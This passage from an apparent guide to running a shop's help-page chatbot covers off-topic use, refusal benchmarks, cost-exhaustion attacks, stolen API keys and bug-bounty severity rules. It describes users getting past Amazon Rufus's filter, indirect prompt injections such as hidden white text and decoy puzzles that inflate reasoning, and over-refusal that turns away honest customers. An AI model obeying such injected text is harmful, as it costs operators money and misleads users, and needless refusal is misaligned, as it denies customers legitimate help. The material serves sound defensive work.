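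Other evidence suggests that Pepper could write code. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's own page, which also names Amelia as the system behind Pepper but says that Pepper could solve programming puzzles. Both can be true, because a supplier can add a language model to an older product. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud* (2025) calls Pepper one of the ways Chipotle deploys AI, which is consistent with Pepper being able to write code or not. The strongest evidence is the project itself, a coding assistant that depended on Pepper. If Pepper could not write code, the assistant would have been useless, and Chipotle would have had little reason to cut it off.

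Even that evidence has gaps. The project's page is partly a prank, Gizmodo quotes nobody from Chipotle, and the 824 people who had bookmarked the project may never have run it. Pepper probably could write code by June, but the March picture may still have been fake.

Amazon's case is less doubtful. Fast Company reports that Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, ran on Anthropic's Claude and that a simple keyword filter was supposed to limit it to shopping questions. Users claimed they got past the filter and used a premium model for free through the Amazon app. CX Foundation found in late March 2026 that Rufus was still answering off-topic questions, more than two weeks after a widely shared post recommended it as a way to use Claude for free.

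### Terms of use and computer crime

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. The legal experts Gizmodo interviewed thought ChipotlAI Max was highly unlikely to have broken this law merely by using a chatbot that was free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a privacy and cybercrime lawyer, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password, and compared the project to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

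Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, was more worried about the project's page, where Dezendorf invited other developers to do the same to other large companies' chatbots and gave them instructions. In Lev-Aritz's view, the invitation establishes intent, which could strengthen a case under the Act, and every added chatbot gives another company a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project was "definitely not legal".

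A claim for breach of the terms of use looks simpler but might not be worth much. Chipotle's terms forbid users to alter its services except as reasonably necessary for their intended purpose. Lev-Aritz thought that routing the chatbot into a coding tool fell outside this exception, but that the company would struggle to quantify its losses. Someone who only types a coding question into the chat window has arguably altered nothing. The furniture shop could write terms that limit the assistant to customer service. It would not sue someone for requesting a poem, but the terms might help against a person who builds a product on the assistant.

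### How well a system prompt keeps a model on topic

The easiest control to add is a narrow system prompt that lists what the assistant may help with and how to answer any other request. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works, using system prompts written for 21 imaginary assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, its permitted and forbidden tasks, a standard refusal and some examples, so the models had much clearer instructions than many real help pages give.

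Each assistant then received three sets of questions in English:

- 50 on-topic questions, which three people had checked against the assistant's rules
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions, taken from a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions
- the same 3,351 questions disguised as on-topic ones, which another model had reworded to suit the assistant

For the furniture shop, a disguised question might be a physics problem about a sofa sliding down a ramp.

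The first three columns of figures below are from Lei and colleagues. The last column applies each model's refusal rate for on-topic questions to the furniture shop, assuming that 19,000 of its 20,000 monthly questions are on topic.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Honest questions the shop would turn away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
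| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | about 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | about 1,000 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | about 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | about 630 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | about 6,700 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | about 19 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | about 72 |

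Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. If *A* is the share of on-topic questions accepted and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is

2*AR* / (*A* + *R*).

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly equal scores, 97.45 and 97.09, but the formula doesn't account for the ratio of honest to off-topic questions. On a page where 95% of questions are honest, Gemini 2.5 Pro would turn away nearly 30 times as many customers as Claude Opus 4.1, while refusing a few dozen more off-topic questions. An operator should look at the refusal rates for honest and off-topic questions separately.

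These figures only roughly indicate what a real shop would see, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and visitors to a help page seldom ask exam questions. The on-topic rates are based on 1,050 questions per model, so Claude Opus 4.1's 0.19% is two refusals. The large differences are still informative. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every exam question asked plainly.

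Lei and colleagues argue that off-topic use risks more than a few wasted tokens. They say an assistant that answers a harmless but forbidden question has "fundamentally lost control", and that this signals a risk of costly failures like Air Canada's. The comparison is poor because Moffatt asked the airline about its own fares. A model that refused every off-topic question could have given the same wrong answer, since staying on topic doesn't ensure accuracy.

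### Reminders, reasoning and earlier mistakes

An easy improvement is to remind the model of its instructions after the visitor's question, as in prompt sandwiching. In one version, Lei and colleagues added a line telling the model to forget the text above, return to the system prompt and respond appropriately. With this line, Llama-3.3 refused 85.43% of disguised questions, up from 4.21%, and still accepted 98.29% of on-topic ones. Another version had the model reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, which removes much of the disguise. GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions rose from 63.35% to 74.52%.

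The same reminder can make another model reject many on-topic questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 96.67% of them without the reminder and only 56.57% with it, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that such reminders work "without materially compromising helpfulness". The shop would have to test the reminder on its own model, and again after changing models.

Letting a model reason before it answers has equally uneven effects. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at refusing, and their averages for the Qwen-3 family support this. But two of the seven models tested both ways improved a great deal. With reasoning, the 30-billion-parameter model went from refusing 81.89% of plain off-topic questions to 99.52%, while the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 96.52% to 37.91%. (Parameters are the model's weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size.)

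How often a model refuses off-topic questions also depends on the language. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only about half in Chinese. A shop whose customers write in several languages needs test questions in all of them.

Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer another. In a further test, Lei and colleagues gave a human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that the model had previously accepted, then a plain one. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.60% to 52.99%, and Phi-4's fell from 87.55% to 58.67%, though the rates for Gemma-3 and Mistral hardly changed. The earlier exchange stays in the conversation history, where it may serve as an example of how the assistant responds.

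### Controls outside the main model

CX Foundation quotes the analyst Ian Jacobs, who advises brands to enforce scope in the product as well as in the prompt. Many operators would do this with a topic classifier, a guardrail that scores each question before it reaches the main model. If the score passes the operator's chosen cut-off, the server sends a standard reply without calling the main model.

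The simplest classifier learns one shop's subjects from examples, but a shop that has not yet opened its help page has none. The GovTech study addressed this problem by judging each question against the developer's system prompt. The same classifier can then serve a furniture shop and a tax office, because each supplies its own description of which questions are on topic. A vague system prompt makes the filter less precise.

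Classifiers have trouble with short follow-ups. "And in blue?" makes sense only after an earlier question, for example about a sofa, so the classifier needs some of the conversation as context. The visitor's recent messages are safer to include than the assistant's replies, since an earlier off-topic reply could make the next request look normal. Greetings and thanks need an exception, or the filter will block them as off-topic.

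Fixed intents go further. The server answers questions that fit a short list of purposes with approved replies or ordinary code, and refers everything else to the staff. Visitors never receive text written by a model, so they can't use the assistant for unrelated tasks, but they also can't have an open conversation with it about relevant topics such as cushions.

A smaller model makes off-topic answers cheaper and less attractive, since few developers will go to much trouble for bad code. But the smallest models are the easiest to get off-topic answers from. With reasoning turned off, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model refused 98.96% of plain off-topic questions, the 4-billion one 59.57% and the 1.7-billion one 18.53%. A shop that chooses a very small model to save money will therefore probably need a separate classifier to detect off-topic use.

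### What a filter costs honest customers

Suppose that 5% of the furniture shop's 20,000 monthly questions are off-topic, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It stops

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 off-topic questions

and turns away

19,000 × 0.02 = 380 honest ones.

About 30% of the questions it blocks are honest. That proportion depends heavily on how much off-topic use there was to begin with:

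| Off-topic share of questions | Off-topic questions stopped | Honest questions turned away | Honest share of blocked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 396 | 69% |
| 5% | 900 | 380 | 30% |
| 20% | 3,600 | 320 | 8% |

The shop can estimate its share of off-topic questions by reading a random sample of its logs. If the true share is 5%, a sample of 400 questions will usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%. The sample may also show that the shop has defined its purpose too narrowly. If dozens of people ask about wine stains, for example, the shop should probably write a page on the subject.

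In the 5% case, the filter costs more than it saves. Stopping 900 off-topic questions at 2p each saves £18 a month. If a quarter of the 380 honest customers then contact the staff, at £3 each, the shop spends £285, and some of the others may buy their sofas elsewhere. The filter would break even only if each off-topic question cost about 32p, which at the same price per token means about 32,000 tokens. A visitor who wants a poem will never use that many, but a coding assistant that sends whole files with each request might.

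The shop can reduce its losses by moving the cut-off so that it blocks only the questions the classifier is surest are off-topic. Suppose it now blocks 60% of off-topic questions (600) and 0.2% of honest ones (38). The staff cost falls to about £29 and the break-even point to about 5p per off-topic question, which is still more than the 2p each one costs.

### When to put up with it

longform.social's *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that the best response to people who use a company's chatbot for free computing may be to ignore them and concentrate on serving customers. For a small shop with a cheap model and a trickle of odd questions, the arithmetic supports this. Lev-Aritz likewise thought that Chipotle's costs were not meaningfully affected, although CX Foundation had warned that the company risked sinking significant sums into tokens. Neither gives a figure for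 what Chipotle actually spent.

There is less reason to ignore off-topic use when someone could be harmed by acting on the answer. A wrong dose of medicine or bad legal advice can do far more damage than the cost of the tokens, and a filter aimed only at those subjects will wrongly block far fewer furniture questions than one that tries to exclude everything except furniture. Automated use is the other exception, because software can turn a 2p nuisance into a large bill. Limits on tokens and requests control volume without anyone having to judge what is on topic.

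The shop can also make it easy for customers to get past a wrong decision by the classifier. When the classifier flags a question as off-topic, the assistant can reply that it helps with furniture and orders, and offer a button labelled "my question is about a product or an order" that sends the question through anyway. This delays an honest customer by a few seconds. A student who wants help with homework can press the button too, which costs the shop 2p.

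## Cost exhaustion

A student who gets the furniture shop's assistant to write one essay costs the shop pennies, but a script that sends a long request every second can cost it tens of thousands of dollars a day. The requests might come from a competitor trying to harm the shop or from faulty software.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) distinguishes denial of service, where an attacker's inputs slow or stop the system for legitimate users, from denial of wallet, where heavy use makes the service too expensive to run. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal definition of denial of wallet to work on serverless computing, where a company pays a cloud provider each time its code runs. A flood of requests slows an ordinary website on a rented server without raising the rent, but a page with a language model may keep answering, and each answer adds to the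 bill. OWASP covers both harms under "unbounded consumption", a risk that has moved up its list.

### What one question costs

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for the tokens it writes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Suppose the shop pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An ordinary question to Version A has about 1,500 input tokens, most of them in the system prompt and the returns policy, and 300 output tokens. It costs

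1,500 × $3/1,000,000 + 300 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.009.

The shop's 20,000 monthly questions therefore cost $180. A hostile request with 100,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens costs $0.30 + $0.12 = $0.42, about 47 times as much as an ordinary one. A script that sends one every second spends the shop's usual monthly bill in about seven minutes, and

86,400 × $0.42 = $36,288 in a day.

The assumed prices match what Anthropic still charges for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The table repeats the calculation for newer models, using late 2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google.

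| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 20,000 ordinary questions | One hostile request | One hostile request a second for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6 | $0.014 | $1,210 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $45 | $0.105 | $9,072 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $120 | $0.28 | $24,192 |
| Assumed prices | $3 / $15 | $180 | $0.42 | $36,288 |
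| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $240 | $0.56 | $48,384 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $480 | $1.12 | $96,768 |

A cheaper model greatly reduces the damage, but the hostile request still costs 47 times as much as the ordinary one, because output costs five times as much as input for every model in the table. Haiku 5.5 also has a price step that an attacker could exploit. If a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request, so one extra token can raise the cost from 1.4 cents to 7 cents.

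These prices will change soon. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a cut from the previous version's $10 and $50.

Tools can add separate fees. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so each search costs one cent, slightly more than the full cost of an ordinary answer from the shop. The operator also pays for the tokens in the search results.

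Providers discount text they have recently processed, which OpenAI bills as a third term, "cached input". The discount helps with the system prompt, which is the same in every request, but not with an attacker's new text. Anthropic charges 25% extra to store text for five minutes, so a shop that automatically caches whole prompts pays more for a hostile request than the formula gives.

### How a cheap request becomes an expensive one

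Long inputs take very little bandwidth to send. Anthropic estimates that a 10 kB web page contains about 2,500 tokens, and a 500 kB research paper about 125,000. At that ratio, 100,000 tokens take up 400 kB, which an ordinary home connection can send every second.

The visitor may not have to send the text again, because the server adds earlier messages to each new prompt. Someone who pastes in a long document and then types "ok" 40 times makes the shop pay for the document 41 times. The shop has to limit the length of the whole prompt, because a limit on each message would not prevent these repeated charges.

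Without limits, the most a single request can cost depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists maximums of 922,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens for that model. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a request that reaches both maximums costs at least $15.62.

Visitors can also lengthen the output. A model keeps writing until it produces a token that marks the end of its answer, and *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes an attack designed to delay that token as long as possible. A visitor can simply ask for a very long answer. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists subtler methods, such as expanding a question into a tree of related ones that the answer has to cover. Some attacks in the survey require changing the model's weights or training data, which a visitor to a help page cannot do.

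Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the visitor usually sees only the answer. The operator pays for both, so a one-line reply can cost as much as an essay. Google's price list, for example, describes its output price as "including thinking tokens".

In Version B, tool calls multiply the input, because each new call to the model includes all the earlier tool results. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the total. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result has *T*, then *N* calls to the model use

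*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

input tokens. The refund on order 4417 took three calls. With a 1,500-token prompt and 500-token results, it used 6,000 input tokens, which cost less than two cents. If each result had 10,000 tokens and instructions in it kept the model going for 20 calls, the total would be 1.93 million tokens, or $5.79. Doubling the calls to 40 would roughly quadruple the cost, to $23.58.

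Zhang and colleagues tested this with a malicious tool that returned padded results and encouraged further calls. Across 243 runs with six families of models, the worst session used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. But the most expensive attack session cost only $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one. Such a high ratio at such a low cost implies that the first prompt was very short. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), another study of tool calls, found an increase of up to 658 times in output tokens, according to Zhang and colleagues.

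The attacker in these tests controlled a tool that the model already used, such as an outside lookup service. The furniture shop is less exposed because it wrote its own order lookup, but a customer could still type a very long delivery note. The server can shorten old tool results before sending them again, but it shouldn't delete them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, models completed only 2 when the server deleted the history and 10 or 11 when the server compressed it.

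Similar loops also start by accident. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of unintended spending from users of 21 open-source projects for building AI agents. A common cause is a program that repeatedly retries a failed step, at a few cents each time, until somebody looks at the bill. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the reports show that these accidents happen in many projects but not how often.

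### Inputs that slow a model down

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that these work because two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that sponge examples increased energy use and delay about 30 times on language models whose internal workings the attackers could inspect. It also reports that, without such access, a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Singh and colleagues cite a more recent attack on the systems that serve language models, which increased delays by up to 280 times.

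Reasoning models are easier to slow down, because an attacker can give them a problem that takes long reasoning to solve. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested short puzzles on ten models. Prompts averaging 60 tokens produced an average of 17,096 output tokens, a ratio of about 287. At the shop's assumed prices, that output costs 26 cents, so the request costs about 29 times as much as an ordinary question. A limit on input length would not stop this attack, because 60 tokens is a normal length for a question about a sofa.

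*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides a decoy puzzle in a web page that the model reads, with a plausible reason to solve it before answering the user. In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 tokens to reply, correctly, that nobody has. With a decoy in the source text, it gave the same answer but used 10,624 tokens.

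The table shows average reasoning tokens without and with a decoy, on two collections of factual questions supplied with source texts.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |

The 46-fold increase mostly reflects how little reasoning o1 normally needs for SQuAD. Under attack, o1 used about 7,000 tokens on both collections, and the operator's bill depends on the number of tokens rather than the relative increase. The most effective decoys were long rather than difficult. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on problems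 with many small steps they can check.

The multiples are hard to compare because ReasoningBomb's 287 is the ratio of output to input, whereas Kumar and colleagues compare the amount of reasoning with and without an attack. When they tried ReasoningBomb on o1, it barely increased the model's reasoning.

Newer models did not resist the decoys any better. On FreshQA, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues report that the price per token also rose more than 16 times, from $3 to $50 per million, but they appear to compare an input price with an output price. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models in Claude 3.7's period, so the increase was closer to threefold.

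A decoy in a review would add little to the furniture shop's bill. An extra 3,900 reasoning tokens cost about 6 cents, so if 500 customers a month ask about the sofa, the attack adds roughly $30 a month. The longer wait may be a bigger problem than the expense, because it could annoy those customers. Since the answers remain correct, the shop might not notice the attack until it checks its token counts.

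None of the three prompt-injection detectors that Kumar and colleagues tested caught the decoys. Rewriting the source text before the main model read it worked much better than the paper's verdict of "largely ineffective" suggests. With a general-purpose decoy, rewriting cut reasoning from more than six times the normal amount to about half the normal amount. With decoys tailored to the text, reasoning was still 1.5 times the normal amount after rewriting. Accuracy fell from 60% without an attack to 50% with the general-purpose decoy and 40% with the tailored ones, and each rewrite needs another model call.

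A simpler option for a help page is to limit how much the model reasons, which some providers let the operator do. Questions about returns seldom need much reasoning. If the server adjusts the limit for each question, Kumar and colleagues advise basing it only on trusted text, such as the user's question, because an attacker could write a review that makes an easy question look hard.

### Token caps and request limits

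Suppose the shop allows at most 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per request, and 30 requests an hour from each visitor. The most expensive permitted request costs

2,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 500 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.0135,

and a visitor who makes 30 of these every hour costs the shop $9.72 a day instead of $36,288.

The system prompt and the retrieved policy count toward the input cap. If they take up 1,400 tokens, only 600 remain for the question and the earlier conversation. The server can drop the oldest messages if the input would exceed the cap. The output cap can cut an answer off in mid-sentence, so the system prompt should also ask for short answers.

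Writers disagree about whether an output cap covers hidden reasoning. Khan states that providers charge for reasoning tokens beyond the cap. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may reach the cap and pay for an empty answer, which implies that it covers reasoning. An operator can find out by setting a low cap, asking the model a hard question and checking how many output tokens the provider charges for.

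In Version B, the shop should also limit how many model calls one question can trigger. If a question can lead to five calls, each at the maximum size, the shop's daily cost for the visitor rises from $9.72 to $48.60.

Limits per visitor depend on recognising the visitor. If the server does this with a cookie, a script can delete it. Network addresses are harder to change, but an attacker can rent thousands of them, and everyone in an office may share one, so a strict limit also blocks honest customers. Accounts work better if creating one takes some effort, such as confirming a phone number. With 1,000 addresses or accounts, an attacker who stays within every limit can still cost the shop $9,720 a day, and about 3,700 would bring the cost back to the original $36,288. The shop therefore also needs a limit on its total spending.

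### How a spending ceiling causes an outage

A spending ceiling stops all calls to the model once the bill reaches a chosen amount. If the shop sets a monthly ceiling of $500 but no other limits, one script can reach it in about 20 minutes. The shop loses no more than $500, but its customers have no assistant for the rest of the month. Zhang and colleagues describe the same choice for agents, where an attack keeps adding to the bill unless the operator sets a budget, in which case the attack interrupts the agent's work.

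Token caps and request limits make the $500 ceiling much harder to reach. One visitor sending requests at the maximum rate would cost about $292 a month, which is still under the ceiling when added to $180 of ordinary use. Ten such visitors would reach the ceiling in about five days, and a hundred would reach it in about twelve hours.

An hourly ceiling shortens the outage. The shop normally spends about 25 cents an hour, so a ceiling of $2 leaves room for busy periods and limits the loss to $48 a day. Customers get the assistant back within an hour of the attack ending. But a lower ceiling is easier to reach. Five visitors at the maximum rate can use up $2 an hour, so they could make the assistant unavailable for part of every hour until they stop.

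The shop can reserve part of each hour's budget for logged-in customers, so that anonymous visitors cannot use it all. It should also decide what the page does when the budget runs out. The page could show approved replies to common questions and a contact form, which use no tokens and are more useful than a chatbot that doesn't respond.

A fixed budget can also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 tasks with a spending cap of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. When the software allowed more spending while a task was making progress, the agent completed 22. For the shop, a cap low enough to stop every loop might also cut off the customer with the most complicated refund.

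A spending ceiling works only if the server tracks spending correctly. If 50 requests arrive together and the server checks the balance for each before charging for any, all 50 can go ahead when only a dollar is left. Khan tested this kind of race with several agents sharing a budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unsafe counter, but never with one that handled requests in turn. The safest method is to reserve the highest possible cost before each call and return the unused part afterwards.

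Providers also limit how fast each account can use their models, and Anthropic's limits are lowest for new accounts. Such a limit may keep a small shop's bill well below $36,288 a day. But requests from the attacker and the customers count toward the same limit, so an attacker who uses it up can still block everybody else.

### Stolen keys

Some of the largest documented bills come from requests that bypass the chat window. Anyone who obtains the server's key can send requests directly to the provider at the operator's expense. The page's token caps and request limits don't apply, because these requests never reach the shop's server.

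In February 2026, a thief used an API key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run up $82,314.44 in charges for Google's Gemini models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* draws on a Reddit post by one of the developers. The developers usually spent $180 a month, the same as the furniture shop, and feared bankruptcy. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* dates the misuse to 11 and 12 February. The thief spent about $41,000 a day, slightly more than the hostile script in the shop example. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports the developers' account that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

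Other owners have described their losses on Google's developer forum:

- The owner who posted *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* lost the money in about 40 minutes on 28 April 2026. The key was in the code that the page sends to every visitor's browser. The project had been idle since November, and Google suspended it shortly after the spike.
- *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* concerns a key from 2018, which the organisation had created for Google Maps. The dispute had been open for more than two months.
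- The owner behind *Unauthorized Gemini API usage caused $3,700 bill* revoked the key and took the application down, so the theft caused an outage as well as a bill.

These accounts come from the owners, and people with small losses or quick refunds have less reason to post. They show how large a bill can become before anyone stops it, but not how often keys are stolen. None describes an attack through a chat page. The closest evidence of that is the 13 chatbots Kaya and colleagues found that had run out of quota, and nobody knows who used it up.

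The shop should keep its key on the server, since anyone can read a page's code in the browser. It should also delete keys for projects it no longer uses and check whether old keys work with newer, more expensive services. The shop also needs a spending limit that the provider enforces, because a thief can bypass a limit in the shop's own software. If the help page has a separate key with its own low limit, the shop can revoke that key after a theft without disrupting anything else.

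## How the severity of a threat is judged

The owner of a stolen API key can see the financial damage on a bill, but the harm from an insult in a chat window can't be measured that way, and people disagree about whether it matters. Suppose a visitor to Version A of the furniture shop's help page spends ten minutes getting the assistant to produce a rant about sofas, full of swearing. The visitor gets the response they wanted, and nobody else sees it.

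### An answer that only its provoker sees

Willison (2023) argued in *Prompt injection* that such a trick is "not a crisis" in simple applications, like the translation page, that show their output only to the person who typed the text. But developers had begun to let models search email and run code, and Willison thought this turned prompt injection from a curiosity into a genuine danger.

In November 2024, the British government applied similar reasoning to an experimental assistant for questions about business and trade. The Government Digital Service admitted in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it had already seen jailbreaks in testing and that they would remain possible. But it expected harmful answers to reach only people who deliberately tried to force them, not ordinary users.

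Willison's argument depends on who sees a harmful answer, while the government's depends on who causes it. The government's argument is weaker because honest visitors sometimes get harmful answers too, as The Information's reporter found. The Government Digital Service had also invested heavily in guardrails and planned to monitor the pilot closely, and those precautions protect honest visitors.

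### Whether the harm stops with the visitor

Willison's argument holds only if the answer stays in one browser, and operators can easily be wrong about whether it does. For example, Lenovo's support staff could open customers' chats, and a shop's own staff may read its logs.

Severity also depends on who wrote the text in the prompt. Willison describes how the academic Mark Riedl added a line of white text to a profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing then did so when people asked about him. Only the person who asked saw each answer, but that person hadn't tricked Bing. Version A therefore passes the test only if its prompts contain just the visitor's words and the shop's own documents.

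The visitor must also be unable to reach anything else. Even in Version A, this means there can be no passwords in the system prompt and no private letters in the document store. In Version B, the visitor must also be unable to get any refund that the ordinary returns form would have rejected.

Some answers are dangerous even if only one person reads them. A visitor could use instructions for making a weapon against other people. A visitor in distress could coax the assistant into describing methods of self-harm, in which case the person who prompted the answer is also the one it endangers. The shop adds little to the danger from weapon instructions if they are easy to find online, but the danger to a visitor in distress doesn't depend on whether the information is new.

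That leaves publicity. Willison wrote before the screenshots of the Chevrolet and DPD chatbots spread. Suppose 50 visitors a month provoke an ugly answer, and one such answer in 10,000 leads the shop to switch off its assistant for a month, at the earlier estimate of £15,000. The average cost is

50 × 1/10,000 × £15,000 = £75 a month.

The shop would lose nothing in most years and £15,000 about once every 17 years on average. These odds are invented, and they would be worse for a government department or a famous brand, because journalists take more interest in such organisations.

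If Version A passes the other tests, Willison is right that the rant is not a crisis. The rant can still harm the shop, and how much depends more on how well known the shop is than on what the model can do.

Willison told the analyst firm RedMonk that people often confuse moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attack from leaking private data or misusing tools. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws make much the same distinction.

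### What large companies pay to prevent

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw privately so that the company can fix it. The published bounty rules are useful evidence because they show which flaws a company will pay for.

Google's AI products used to come under its general *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set rewards by impact and probability, from public credit with no money to $13,337. The rules excluded jailbreaks and false answers that a user produced "in your own session", which is close to Willison's condition. They covered injections that a victim could not see and that changed the victim's account. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

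In October 2025, Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. The same attack on a less important product, such as AI Studio, earns up to $15,000. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for both of these product groups and up to $10,000 for Google's remaining products. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

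Google does not pay for reports of content issues, and its *How we’re securing the AI frontier* directs people to a separate channel for them. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions. This presumably covers injections that affect only what the model writes, since an injection is also an obvious way to change a victim's account.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) introduced a scale that grades the severity of AI flaws in words. In the version current in June 2026, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is Important, one step lower. Microsoft treats these classes as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is. It rated SearchLeak, the attack on Copilot, as Critical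 even though the user had to click a link.

Microsoft accepts some reports of offensive content, including hate speech and profanity. It classes each one as in or out of scope and gives it no severity rating. It does not consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability.

OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty. The new bounty covers third-party injections that make a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it will not pay for.

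| What the attacker achieves | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a victim's account or acts in the victim's name | Up to $20,000 | Critical, or Important if the victim must click | Eligible if it works at least half the time |
| Takes a victim's sensitive data | Up to $15,000 | Critical, or Important if the victim must click | Eligible if it works at least half the time |
| Gets a rude answer in their own session | Nothing | No severity rating | Out of scope |

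All three companies put harm to another user far above an ugly answer, whatever trick the attacker used.

OpenAI's 50% threshold probably helps staff to confirm reports, but it is a poor test of severity because an attack's success rate is a measure of likelihood. A planted review that works in 1% of conversations would fall below the threshold, yet could still harm five of the 500 customers who ask about the sofa each month.

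The threshold is also hard to apply with only a few trials. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten trials, and one with a true success rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

### Why a small operator needs different rules

If the shop copied these rules and ignored all of the model's output, it would miss the false answers most likely to cost it money. Google's earlier rules put false answers in the same excluded category as jailbreaks, and Microsoft lists false content as a concern when someone intends to deceive. Air Canada had to pay for a false answer its chatbot gave about the airline's fares, though nobody had tried to trick the chatbot.

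A company may exclude a problem from its bug bounty for reasons other than low severity. Google says it excludes content issues because a reward programme is the wrong format for them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but runs private ones for certain harms, such as answers that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Some jailbreaks have very serious consequences for a provider. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The article argues that researchers need better channels for reporting such flaws. The shop needs a channel too, and if it tells people not to report bad answers as security flaws, it should give them another address for those reports.

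Providers have begun to grade jailbreaks separately. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale in 2026, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a common one. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four measures:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
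- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The first measure matters most. Comments on the draft are open until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

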